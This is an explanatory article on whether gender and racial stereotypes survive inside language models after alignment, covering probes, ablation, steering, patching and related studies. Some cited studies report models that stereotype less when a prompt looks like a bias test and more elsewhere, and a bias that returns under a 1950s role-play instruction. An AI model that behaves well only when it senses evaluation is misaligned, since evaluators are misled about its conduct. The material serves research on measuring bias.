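# Do stereotypes persist inside language models after alignment training?

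## What would it mean for a stereotype to persist inside a model?

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a large amount of human writing. That writing links social groups with traits, jobs and outcomes (it tends to portray nurses as women and engineers as men, for example), and a model that predicts it well learns these links too. Developers then train the model further, a process called alignment, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful output. Aligned models seldom state a stereotype when asked about it directly, but researchers disagree about whether alignment weakened or deleted the links, or left them in place and changed only the answers.

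OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) overwhelmingly disagrees with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but it can still follow the same stereotype in an indirect task, so whether stereotypes persist is an open question. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and to say which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the weddings workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. The prompt didn't ask about women's abilities, and nobody could object to either assignment for a single couple, so the bias appears only as a tendency over many runs.

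### From text to activations

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each token that might come next.

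When a model processes the words "Julia picked up", the residual stream at the token "Julia" at first holds little beyond the token's identity. As layers add to it, it can come to encode that Julia is a first name, that the person is probably a woman, and perhaps much else. The model uses this information when it processes later tokens. Researchers call the numbers the network computes this way its activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

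Training usually goes in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example conversations, and the model learns to imitate their answers. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better to make the preferred kind of answer more likely, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or through a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Because the later stages adjust the base model's weights, one can compare the same network before and after them, and a stereotype can "persist" in a fairly literal sense.

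### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a model "still has" a stereotype about women and management could mean any of these things:

- The model encodes the person's group. Its activations at "Julia" carry the information that Julia is probably a woman.
- The model encodes a stereotype association. Its activations link women with weddings more closely than with management.
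- The association affects outputs. Because of that link, Julia gets the wedding workshop more often than Ben does.
- The model states the stereotype. It writes that women are poor managers.

A model can encode a person's social group, such as their gender, without encoding any stereotype about that group. Even a model with no stereotypes needs information about Julia's likely gender to continue "Julia picked up" with "her keys". So if a classifier can predict gender from the activations at "Julia", that doesn't show that the model associates women with weddings. Evidence of an association has to come from other tests, such as finding that gender can also be predicted from the activations at "nurse", a word with no gender in its meaning.

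A model's activations can also contain an association that doesn't affect a given decision. When the model screens a loan application, for example, it may not use the link between women and weddings, or other information may outweigh it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) is named for such a gap, and its literature review describes a 2021 comparison covering hundreds of trained models and experimental settings. The comparison found no reliable correlation across settings between measures of bias in the models' representations and measures of bias in applications. Researchers who find an association therefore have reason to test the model's decisions, and they still need to run that test to learn whether the association affects them.

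Cases where a stereotype affects a model's output without being stated are easier to find. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models a sentence that mentioned something culturally associated with women or men, then asked for the likely gender of the person in it. Even when the person did not actively engage with the thing mentioned, female-associated concepts raised the rate of "female" answers from 14.2% with a control sentence to 34.8%. No single answer makes a general claim about women, so the association shows up only in the difference between two rates, as it does with Julia and Ben.

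A model can also state stereotypes without applying them. If a teacher asks a model to list common stereotypes about nurses, we can infer very little from the list about how the same model would rank applicants for a nursing job.

Encoded bias is a stereotype association that a researcher measures in a model's activations. Expressed bias is one that a researcher measures in the output, whether the model states it openly or it emerges from a pattern of decisions. Because the network produces the output, expressed bias implies that something inside the network links a group to an outcome. It does not show where that link is, what form it takes, or whether the base model already had it.

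### How the question arose

The distinction between hiding a bias and removing it is older than today's chatbots. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, applied it to word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, learned from the company the word keeps in a corpus. A few years earlier Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed a definition of gender bias for such vectors. They took the direction that runs from "she" to "he" and measured how far each word *w* leans along it:

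bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*), with all vectors scaled to the same length.

They based their remedy on the definition. For every word without gender in its meaning, they set the component along the gender direction to zero, which removed the bias by their own measure.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, 500 in each direction, and had a clustering algorithm sort their "debiased" vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups still matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. This happened because removing one component from each vector leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged, so "nurse" no longer leans towards "she" but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly biased words could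 predict the original bias of 4,000 others with about 89% accuracy. Another debiasing method trained the embeddings from scratch to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, but its vectors still clustered by gender with 85.6% accuracy.

The clustering result in word embeddings also offers a warning about measuring bias in aligned chatbots. A bias score of zero may show only that a method has removed the one direction the score measures. Word embeddings are otherwise very different from aligned chatbots, because they were not trained on human preferences and the clustering result concerns what can be read from the vectors, not any decision.

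Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested a similar suspicion about language models, some of them aligned, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the "matched guise" technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers who differ in language or dialect. The researchers gave the models short texts in either African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") or Standardized American English ("I am so happy ..."), then measured the probability each model assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer. No prompt mentioned race. In one experiment, the text was the only evidence in a hypothetical criminal trial, and the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of Standardized American English in 62.1%.

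That figure pools base models with aligned ones, so it can't isolate the effect of alignment, but two other results provide evidence about it. First, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study trained with RLHF, the adjectives most strongly tied to African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it showed only the dialect. Second, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. On their scale of stereotype strength, overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, while covert ones showed no statistically significant change (0.153 to 0.187). They concluded that human feedback obscures racism on the surface but leaves it unaffected at a deeper level.

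The comparison is suggestive, but it uses nine prompts per condition, too few to rule out a modest change in the covert stereotypes. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also successive products, so comparing them is less controlled than comparing one network before and after a single training step. And the researchers inferred the "deeper level" from output probabilities without examining the activations.

Bai and colleagues extended the comparison between direct and indirect tests to eight models, all of which they describe as trained with RLHF, and to 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 looked close to unbiased on existing benchmarks. For instance, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when questions gave too little information to single out a person. Their own measure adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words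 into paired categories. Models have no comparable reaction time, so the adapted test lists words and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. For gender, the score is the share of the woman's assigned words that are stereotypically female, plus the share of the man's that are stereotypically male, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

In one run, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When asked to attach "black" or "white" to 16 pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 attached "white" to every pleasant word and "black" to every unpleasant one, which gives the maximum score of 1. Across the eight models, the test found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

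The workshop question comes from a companion test of decisions. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the word score. But for this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the word lists it produced first could have influenced its decision. GPT-4 also showed less bias when the researchers asked for a yes or no about one person instead of a choice between two. In the yes-or-no format, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time. Some of the difference between "direct" and "indirect" tests may therefore come from whether the model is judging one person or comparing two.

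Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks a mechanistic explanation. Output tests can show that a stereotype still guides some answers, but researchers have to examine the model's internals to learn what alignment did to the underlying association.

### What alignment might have done

On the suppression account, alignment changes whether a model expresses an association but leaves the association in place. On the removal account, alignment weakens or deletes the association itself. Both accounts explain why GPT-4 disagrees with the statement about women managers. The Julia and Ben example is harder to explain on the removal account, but training may have weakened only the associations its examples covered and left others intact. Different accounts may also fit different models. Bai and colleagues found weaker word associations in smaller models and hypothesize that alignment may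 have erased information there that larger models retained.

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether alignment removes a stereotyped association or only suppresses it. One comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If alignment only suppresses the association, a probe should recover it about as well from the aligned model as from its base model. If alignment removes it, the probe's accuracy should fall towards chance. Given Gonen and Goldberg's findings, a careful reader will want to see that fall with more than one method of reading the activations.

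Interventions, which change the activations while the model runs, test the two accounts more strictly. If alignment training suppressed the stereotype, then weakening whatever the training added should bring the stereotype back in the output, and altering the retained association should shift the model's decisions. If training removed the stereotype, there is nothing to bring back. But a strong enough change to the activations can create a stereotype in a model that had none, so the result is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effects of changes in other directions.

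Researchers can use unfamiliar prompts to test whether stereotypes persist in a model without access to its activations. If alignment training only suppressed the stereotypes, the model should show little bias on prompts that resemble its alignment training or a known bias test, and more bias elsewhere. If training removed them completely, bias should be low everywhere. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-aligned models stereotyped little on tasks whose format signals a bias test and more on other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, leaned against the stereotypes on a question-answering task. Grok-4.1, an xAI model that the study treats as less aligned, chose stereotyped answers consistently across tasks and seldom refused. However, Grok-4.1 is another company's model, not Claude before alignment, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training.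 Both of the study's measures, the stereotype score and the refusal rate, also come from outputs. The results fit suppression well, but they also fit the possibility that training removed some associations and left others.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to match words with names. All of them tended to pair words from Straattaal, an urban youth variety of Dutch, with names that suggest a migration background, and the effect was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude-4.5-sonnet and GPT-5.1. Openly naming the language varieties and ethnic categories raised the scores, close to the maximum in the larger models, whereas a simple version of suppression predicts that they would fall. Perhaps alignment training never marked this pairing as harmful, since it partly reflects who speaks the variety.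 If so, suppression predicts lower scores only for associations that the training treated as objectionable, and a researcher has to know which those were before counting a result as evidence for or against suppression.

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that clearly favoured the in-group and were hostile towards the out-group, but only some of the models with instruction or preference tuning did. Either account would produce that difference, so broad surveys of outputs do not settle the matter.

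Alignment may also stop a concept from becoming active in some contexts. The word "black" in a list can mean a colour or a race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that an aligned version of Meta's Llama 3 represents the word mainly as a colour in such ambiguous lists, but does represent race when the prompt uses names that suggest it. Alignment has therefore not deleted the concept. This also differs from ordinary suppression, in which the model represents the group and the stereotype but keeps both out of its answer. In the ambiguous list, the model barely represents race, and Sun and colleagues suggest that whatever restrains biased answers is therefore never triggered.

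On this account, a probe for race should do worse on ambiguous prompts but stay accurate on explicit ones, so testing only one kind of prompt is not enough to characterize the model. An aligned model could also show more bias than its base model on an indirect task. Strengthening the representation of race should make the answers less biased, whereas it might make them more biased if alignment only filtered the output and left the stereotype intact.

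## How are stereotypes read from and changed in a model's activations?

To find a stereotype inside a model, a researcher must first turn an activation into a score for one property, such as how strongly it leans towards "female". The researcher can then change that score while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

### Reading a property from the activations

One common reading tool is the linear probe. To train one for gender, a researcher:

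1. writes sentences about people whose gender is clear, such as "She is my neighbour" and "He is my neighbour";
2. runs the model on each sentence and saves the residual stream *h* at one layer and one token, often the last;
3. fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) comes out near 1 for women and near 0 for men, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
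4. measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

The term *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the property from other information in the activation, such as the current word, even if the model never does.

A second method skips the fitting. The researcher averages the activations for the sentences about women, giving a vector *f*, and those for the sentences about men, giving *m*. The gender direction is the difference between the two averages:

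*v* = (*f* − *m*) / ‖*f* − *m*‖

Dividing by the length ‖*f* − *m*‖ gives *v* a length of 1, so *h* · *v*, called the projection of *h* onto *v*, measures how far the activation *h* lies along the gender direction. The mean difference and a probe can give different directions, because the mean difference depends only on the two averages, while a probe is trained to separate the individual examples as well as possible.

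Researchers can use a gender direction to test sentences that don't mention gender. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) computed a direction at each layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he". They then gave three open models sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and projected the last token's activation onto the gender direction. They used the last token because only its activation can draw on the whole sentence. To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged each occupation's score over six neutral openings, including "Someone I know" and "A person I met".

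The word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so a score on the female side for "My friend is a nurse" is evidence of a stereotype.

### What a weakened association looks like

Suppose that in a base model "nurse" projects on average to 1.2 on a gender axis where positive means female, and "electrician" to −0.8. Each word's score varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.5, and we can treat this variation as normally distributed noise.

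The simplest classifier puts a threshold at the midpoint, 0.2, and labels everything above it "nurse". Each average is 1.0, or two standard deviations, from the threshold, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

If alignment halves both values, to 0.6 and −0.4, and the noise stays the same, the midpoint moves to 0.1 and each average is only one standard deviation from it. The probe's accuracy falls to 84.1%. The association is half as strong, but a study that tested only whether the probe beats chance (50%) would report that the stereotype is still readable.

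The halving also leaves the ranking of the two words unchanged, as it would for a longer list of occupations. Many studies compare models with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 1 here. Bouchouchi and colleagues note that their own correlations measure how stable the ranking is, not whether the scores have shrunk. A stereotype can therefore weaken even if it is still readable and the ranking stays the same.

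Accuracy can stay the same even when the gap between the two averages shrinks. If alignment had halved the noise along with the averages, the classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time. The gap itself is therefore worth reporting (2.0 before alignment, 1.0 after), along with a measure of separation such as the discriminability index *d*′, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. In the original example, *d*′ falls from 4 to 2.

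### Changing the activations

The simplest intervention is activation steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at some layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how far steering moves each word along the gender direction. With α = −1, "nurse" moves from 1.2 to 0.2 and "electrician" from −0.8 to −1.8. Both words become more male by the same amount, so the gap between them is still 2.0. Steering is therefore useful for testing how the output responds to the gender direction, but it is a poor way to remove a stereotype.

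Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This subtracts 1.2 for "nurse" and −0.8 for "electrician", so both end up at 0. The formula sets the value along *v* to 0 for every sentence, not only on average, so the noise along *v* disappears too. A classifier that uses only the value along *v* can now do no better than chance. Bouchouchi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token. If it were ablated at only one layer, later layers could rebuild the information from what remained.

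Some of the stereotype often remains after *v* is ablated. For example, "nurse" might average 0.5 and "electrician" −0.5 on a second direction at right angles to *v*, with the same noise. Ablating *v* wouldn't change that direction, and a new probe trained along it would still tell the words apart 84.1% of the time. Gonen and Goldberg found a similar effect in word embeddings.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as a layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where the landmark is.

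A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If *p*₁ is the projection in the first run and *p*₂ the projection in the second, the patched activation in the second run is

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*v*

We patch "electrician" into "nurse" by adding −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0 along *v* to the activation for "nurse". This gives it the gender score of "electrician" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model's continuation changes from "she" to "he", the direction seems to carry the stereotype into the output.

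| Intervention | "nurse" | "electrician" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering with α = −1 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching each word's score into the other | −0.8 | 1.2 | −2.0 |

All of these methods need a direction that the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations. It is a small separate network that turns each activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, weighted by those values. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few features at once. The researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is active, labels it, for example as "nursing" or "women", and can turn it up or down as in steering.

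The labels given to sparse autoencoder features may be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. On a real model's activations, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines for steering. It seems safest to treat a label such as "female occupation" as a hypothesis and to run the same checks on that feature as on any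 other direction.

### Has the probe found the stereotype or learned it?

A probe with thousands of weights can fit patterns that have nothing to do with what the model represents. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 examples, however they are labelled. Testing on new sentences rules out this kind of overfitting, but if "nurse" appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can still score well by memorising that "nurse" goes with "female".

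Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same at each occurrence, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only get them right by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

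Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

They also found that selectivity can reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. The same could happen when comparing a base model with its aligned version. If alignment made individual words easier or harder to identify, a probe's accuracy could change without any change in the stereotype.

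*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation contains no information relevant to a control task's random labels. A representation contains the word's identity, so a good score on the control may partly reflect that information. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

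The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching a particular activation would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The study added a control that shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and its probes still beat that control. In a study of gender, the shortcut might be the occupation or the sentence template. Holding out whole occupations, or training on words like "aunt" and testing on words like "nurse", prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising the training words.

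Mean-difference directions need a baseline too, since any direction will give different words somewhat different scores. Bouchouchi and colleagues drew 200 random directions at each layer and measured how widely the occupations spread along each one. They counted the spread along the gender direction as meaningful only if it fell outside the middle 95% of the random results. As a second check, they scored months, languages, diseases and colours, which should have little to do with gender.

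### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe can pick up information that has no effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing information from BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words, and checking what it could no longer do. For each grammatical property, the researchers trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then gave the cleaned activations to BERT's final word-prediction step.

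A probe identified broad parts of speech from BERT's activations with 92.3% accuracy. Removing the directions that probes had found for this information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. So BERT was using something in the probes' directions to predict words.

Probes could tell where a phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the same answer. Removing that information raised word prediction accuracy very slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by about 1.5. Those drops are larger than the ones from random removals, but still very small for information a probe reads so easily. BERT may use phrase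 boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last one.

Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing that property reduced the model's performance. Six is a small sample, but one clear case, such as phrase boundaries, is enough to show that a probe can detect a property the model barely relies on. Even if a probe still places "nurse" on the female side in an aligned model, the model may not treat nurses as women.

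Removing one property from a model's activations can also remove information about others, because properties overlap. If nurses appear mostly in sentences about hospitals, an ablation meant to remove gender may also damage the model's representation of hospitals. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true value of the removed property back to the model and retraining the last step. Performance recovered fully for broad parts of speech. For grammatical dependencies, where the procedure had removed 738 directions, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably taken out unrelated information as well.

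If ablating one gender direction leaves the stereotype in the output, the output may still depend on gender. The model may also represent gender somewhere else, or components that are normally inactive may take over once that direction is removed. Makelov and colleagues mention both possibilities.

### Interventions that change too much, or the wrong thing

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what it writes, if only because later layers then receive activations unlike any in training. The usual control is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), models steered with vectors for the language of the question averaged 65.87 on a multilingual maths test, while models steered with random vectors of the same length averaged 62.43. The real vectors did better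 in 10 of 12 languages, but only the 3.4-point difference is evidence that their direction mattered. The length has to match throughout the run, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used a random direction with the same magnitude as the real intervention at each position.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so it may disturb the model less than a meaningful direction would. A placebo vector is a stricter control. The researcher builds it the same way as the gender vector, but from irrelevant pairs, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", or from the gender pairs with half of the labels swapped. If the placebo shifts the choice between "she" and "he" as much as the gender vector does, the effect isn't specific to gender.

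Testing small values of α also helps. If the direction carries a stereotype, even small values should shift the output slightly, and changing the sign of α should reverse the shift. An effect that appears only at large values, along with garbled text, is much less convincing.

Steering can also fail where we would expect it to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested mean-difference vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of examples, then measured how it changed the model's preference between the two answers on 500 new questions.

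The steering vectors worked on average, but they made the intended behaviour less likely on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors, but the vectors all tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

Braun found two measurements that predicted which datasets would produce poor steering vectors. The first compared the difference within each training pair to the average difference. When these differences pointed in many directions, their average represented none of them well. The second was *d*′, which measures how well the two kinds of example separate along the steering direction. Vectors worked less well when the two kinds overlapped. He suggests that the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single straight line, so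 no single vector can control them. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, multiple-choice questions and behaviours other than stereotyping.

A weak steering effect in an aligned model is poor evidence that alignment removed the stereotype, because the steering vector may fit that model badly. The average effect can also be near zero even when steering changes every answer, for example if steering towards "male" makes half the answers more male and the other half more female. Researchers should report the share of prompts for which steering moved the answer the wrong way.

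Patching a single direction has a stranger problem, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. Suppose one direction, *d*, differs between "nurse" and "electrician", but no later part of the model reads it. Suppose another, *r*, has the same value for both words, but would change "she" to "he" if something moved the activation along it. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Now let the researcher patch along a mixture of the two:

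*v* = (*d* + *r*) / √2

If the words differ by 2 along *d*, they differ by 2/√2 along *v*. Adding that much of *v* to the activation moves it by 1 along both *d* and *r*, and the movement along *r* changes the pronoun. Neither direction contributes to the model's stereotype about nurses in a normal run, so the patch only appears to show where that stereotype is stored. The patch uses a difference along *d* that doesn't affect the model's output to activate a pathway through *r* that is normally inactive.

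The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that makes the patch most effective, because that search favors such a mixture. A mean difference between the same two words would contain none of *r*, because the words don't differ along it. One way to check for a mixture is to remove the disconnected part from *v*. This leaves only *r*, so the two words no longer differ along the direction and the patch stops working. If the model really used the direction, the patch would still work after this removal.

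Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in the layers' internal computations, using one task about names in a sentence and another about recalling facts. They argue that patches to the residual stream, where most of the methods here work, are less prone to it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how the patches were trained and evaluated. Both groups would probably accept that a successful patch needs support from other evidence about how the model does the task.

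### The best test of the suppression account

The cleanest experiment would compare a base model with the aligned version trained from it, using the same prompts and the same probe for both, and then intervene on both. Including the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and preference training would be better still, because researchers could then trace any change to one of the two stages.

A rough formula shows why the experiment needs both the reading and the intervention. If the model behaves approximately linearly, the bias in its output is

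output bias ≈ *g* × *k*

where *g* is the gap between "nurse" and "electrician" along the gender direction, and *k* is how much the output changes for each unit along that direction. Suppose the base model has *g* = 2.0 and *k* = 1.5, for an output bias of 3.0, and alignment reduces that bias to 0.3. On the removal account, *g* might have fallen to 0.2 while *k* stayed at 1.5. On the suppression account, *g* might still be 2.0 while *k* fell to 0.15. The outputs would be identical. Projecting the neutral sentences gives *g*, and steering with small doses gives *k*.

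To test whether alignment removed a stereotyped association, researchers should train a linear probe on the base model's activations and apply it unchanged to the aligned model, then train a new probe on the aligned model by the same method. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, alignment has moved the association to another direction in the activations. If both fail, it is more likely that alignment removed the association, though the model might still represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

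An aligned model normally takes its input in a chat format that the base model wasn't trained on, so the main comparison should use plain text for both. But alignment may restrain stereotypes mainly in chat, so the researcher should also repeat the measurements on the aligned model in its chat format. The prompts should include indirect tasks, like assigning workshops to Julia and Ben, because the aligned model may show no bias when asked direct questions. Ablation can't reduce a bias that is absent from the output, so on those questions it might appear to do nothing, whichever account is right.

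If *g* has survived, the indirect tasks can also show whether *k* recovers when the prompt no longer looks like a question about stereotypes. If *k* recovers, the association can still influence the model's decisions. If *k* stays near zero on every task the researcher tries, the association is still present in the activations, but the model seems unable to use it.

Bouchouchi and colleagues come close to this design. They used the same neutral prompts to measure activations and output before and after fine-tuning against gender bias, and ablated the gender direction in both conditions. However, they started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma rather than base models, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra fine-tuning, not that of the original alignment.

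## Is stereotype information still readable after alignment?

Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to reduce gender bias. The bias in the models' output fell sharply, but a weaker version was still readable in their activations. Studies that compare base models with their aligned versions also tend to find that stereotype information survives, but they measure quite different things, and few show how much survives.

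### Fine-tuning against gender bias

Bouchouchi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and gemma-7b-it on six sets of words. They expected stereotypes for 14 professions and 16 sports, and added months, languages, diseases and colours as controls. They put each word into six neutral openings, such as "My friend is a nurse" or "This person loves boxing", and had each model continue each opening ten times, which gave 60 completions per word.

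A larger Llama model labelled every completion as female, male or neutral, going only by explicit signs such as pronouns. If *F*, *M* and *N* are the numbers of female, male and neutral completions, a word's score is

bias = (*F* − *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *N*)

The score is −1 if every completion describes a man and 1 if every completion describes a woman. For a whole set of words, the researchers computed the polarisation, which measures how far the words' scores lie from the set's own average, μ:

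polarisation = the mean of |bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

A model that writes "he" about everybody therefore has a polarisation of 0, because it doesn't treat nurses and electricians differently.

Before the extra training, Llama almost always described nurses and secretaries as women, and electricians and butchers as men. Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on more than 12,000 examples adapted from five bias datasets. They rewrote every example as a prompt with a completion to imitate, so the training was supervised and used no preference data, even though *GenderAlign* (2024) introduced one of the five as an alignment dataset.

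Llama's output score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17, while its result on a general knowledge test barely changed (0.501 to 0.506). The gendered sets came close to the controls in Llama and Gemma, but less so in Mistral.

At least some of this improvement came from neutral wording. Given "Someone I know is a secretary", the original Llama wrote in one example that "she is married with one child", while the fine-tuned version used "they". Suppose 54 of the 60 completions about electricians described a man before fine-tuning and the other six were neutral, for a score of −0.90. If fine-tuning made 44 of the 54 neutral, the score would be −0.17, even though every completion that mentioned a gender still described a man. A model that had learned to describe nearly as many women as men could get the same score.

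The researchers measured encoded bias by projecting the same sentences onto the gender direction. At each layer, they took the spread of the words' scores and divided it by the average length of the activations. In Llama, fine-tuning reduced this spread for professions and sports, but the spread stayed above the range they found with 200 random directions. The paper's title, *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, is a little stronger than its results, since encoded bias fell too.

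The order of the professions was more stable. Before fine-tuning, the professions that leaned female in Llama's activations were mostly the ones it described as women, and this held from the earliest layers. After fine-tuning, the activations still matched the original model's biased output about as well as before, and they matched the fine-tuned model's output slightly less well.

The encoded gap *g* seems to have shrunk a little and the output bias a lot. If output bias is roughly *g* × *k*, where *k* is the effect of the gap on the output, most of the change would be in *k*. This is a reasonable reading, but the choice between "she" and "they" may not change in proportion to *g*. If "she" was originally only slightly more likely than "they", a small change in the activations could switch many completions from "she" to "they".

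### Bringing the bias back

The researchers next asked the fine-tuned models to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time". Bias returned to about its original level, and in some cases exceeded it.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also ablated the gender direction. In the original Llama, this cut polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning had brought it. In the fine-tuned Llama with the 1950s instruction, it cut polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11. They conclude that the model still encodes the gender associations after fine-tuning, and that these associations help produce the bias when it returns.

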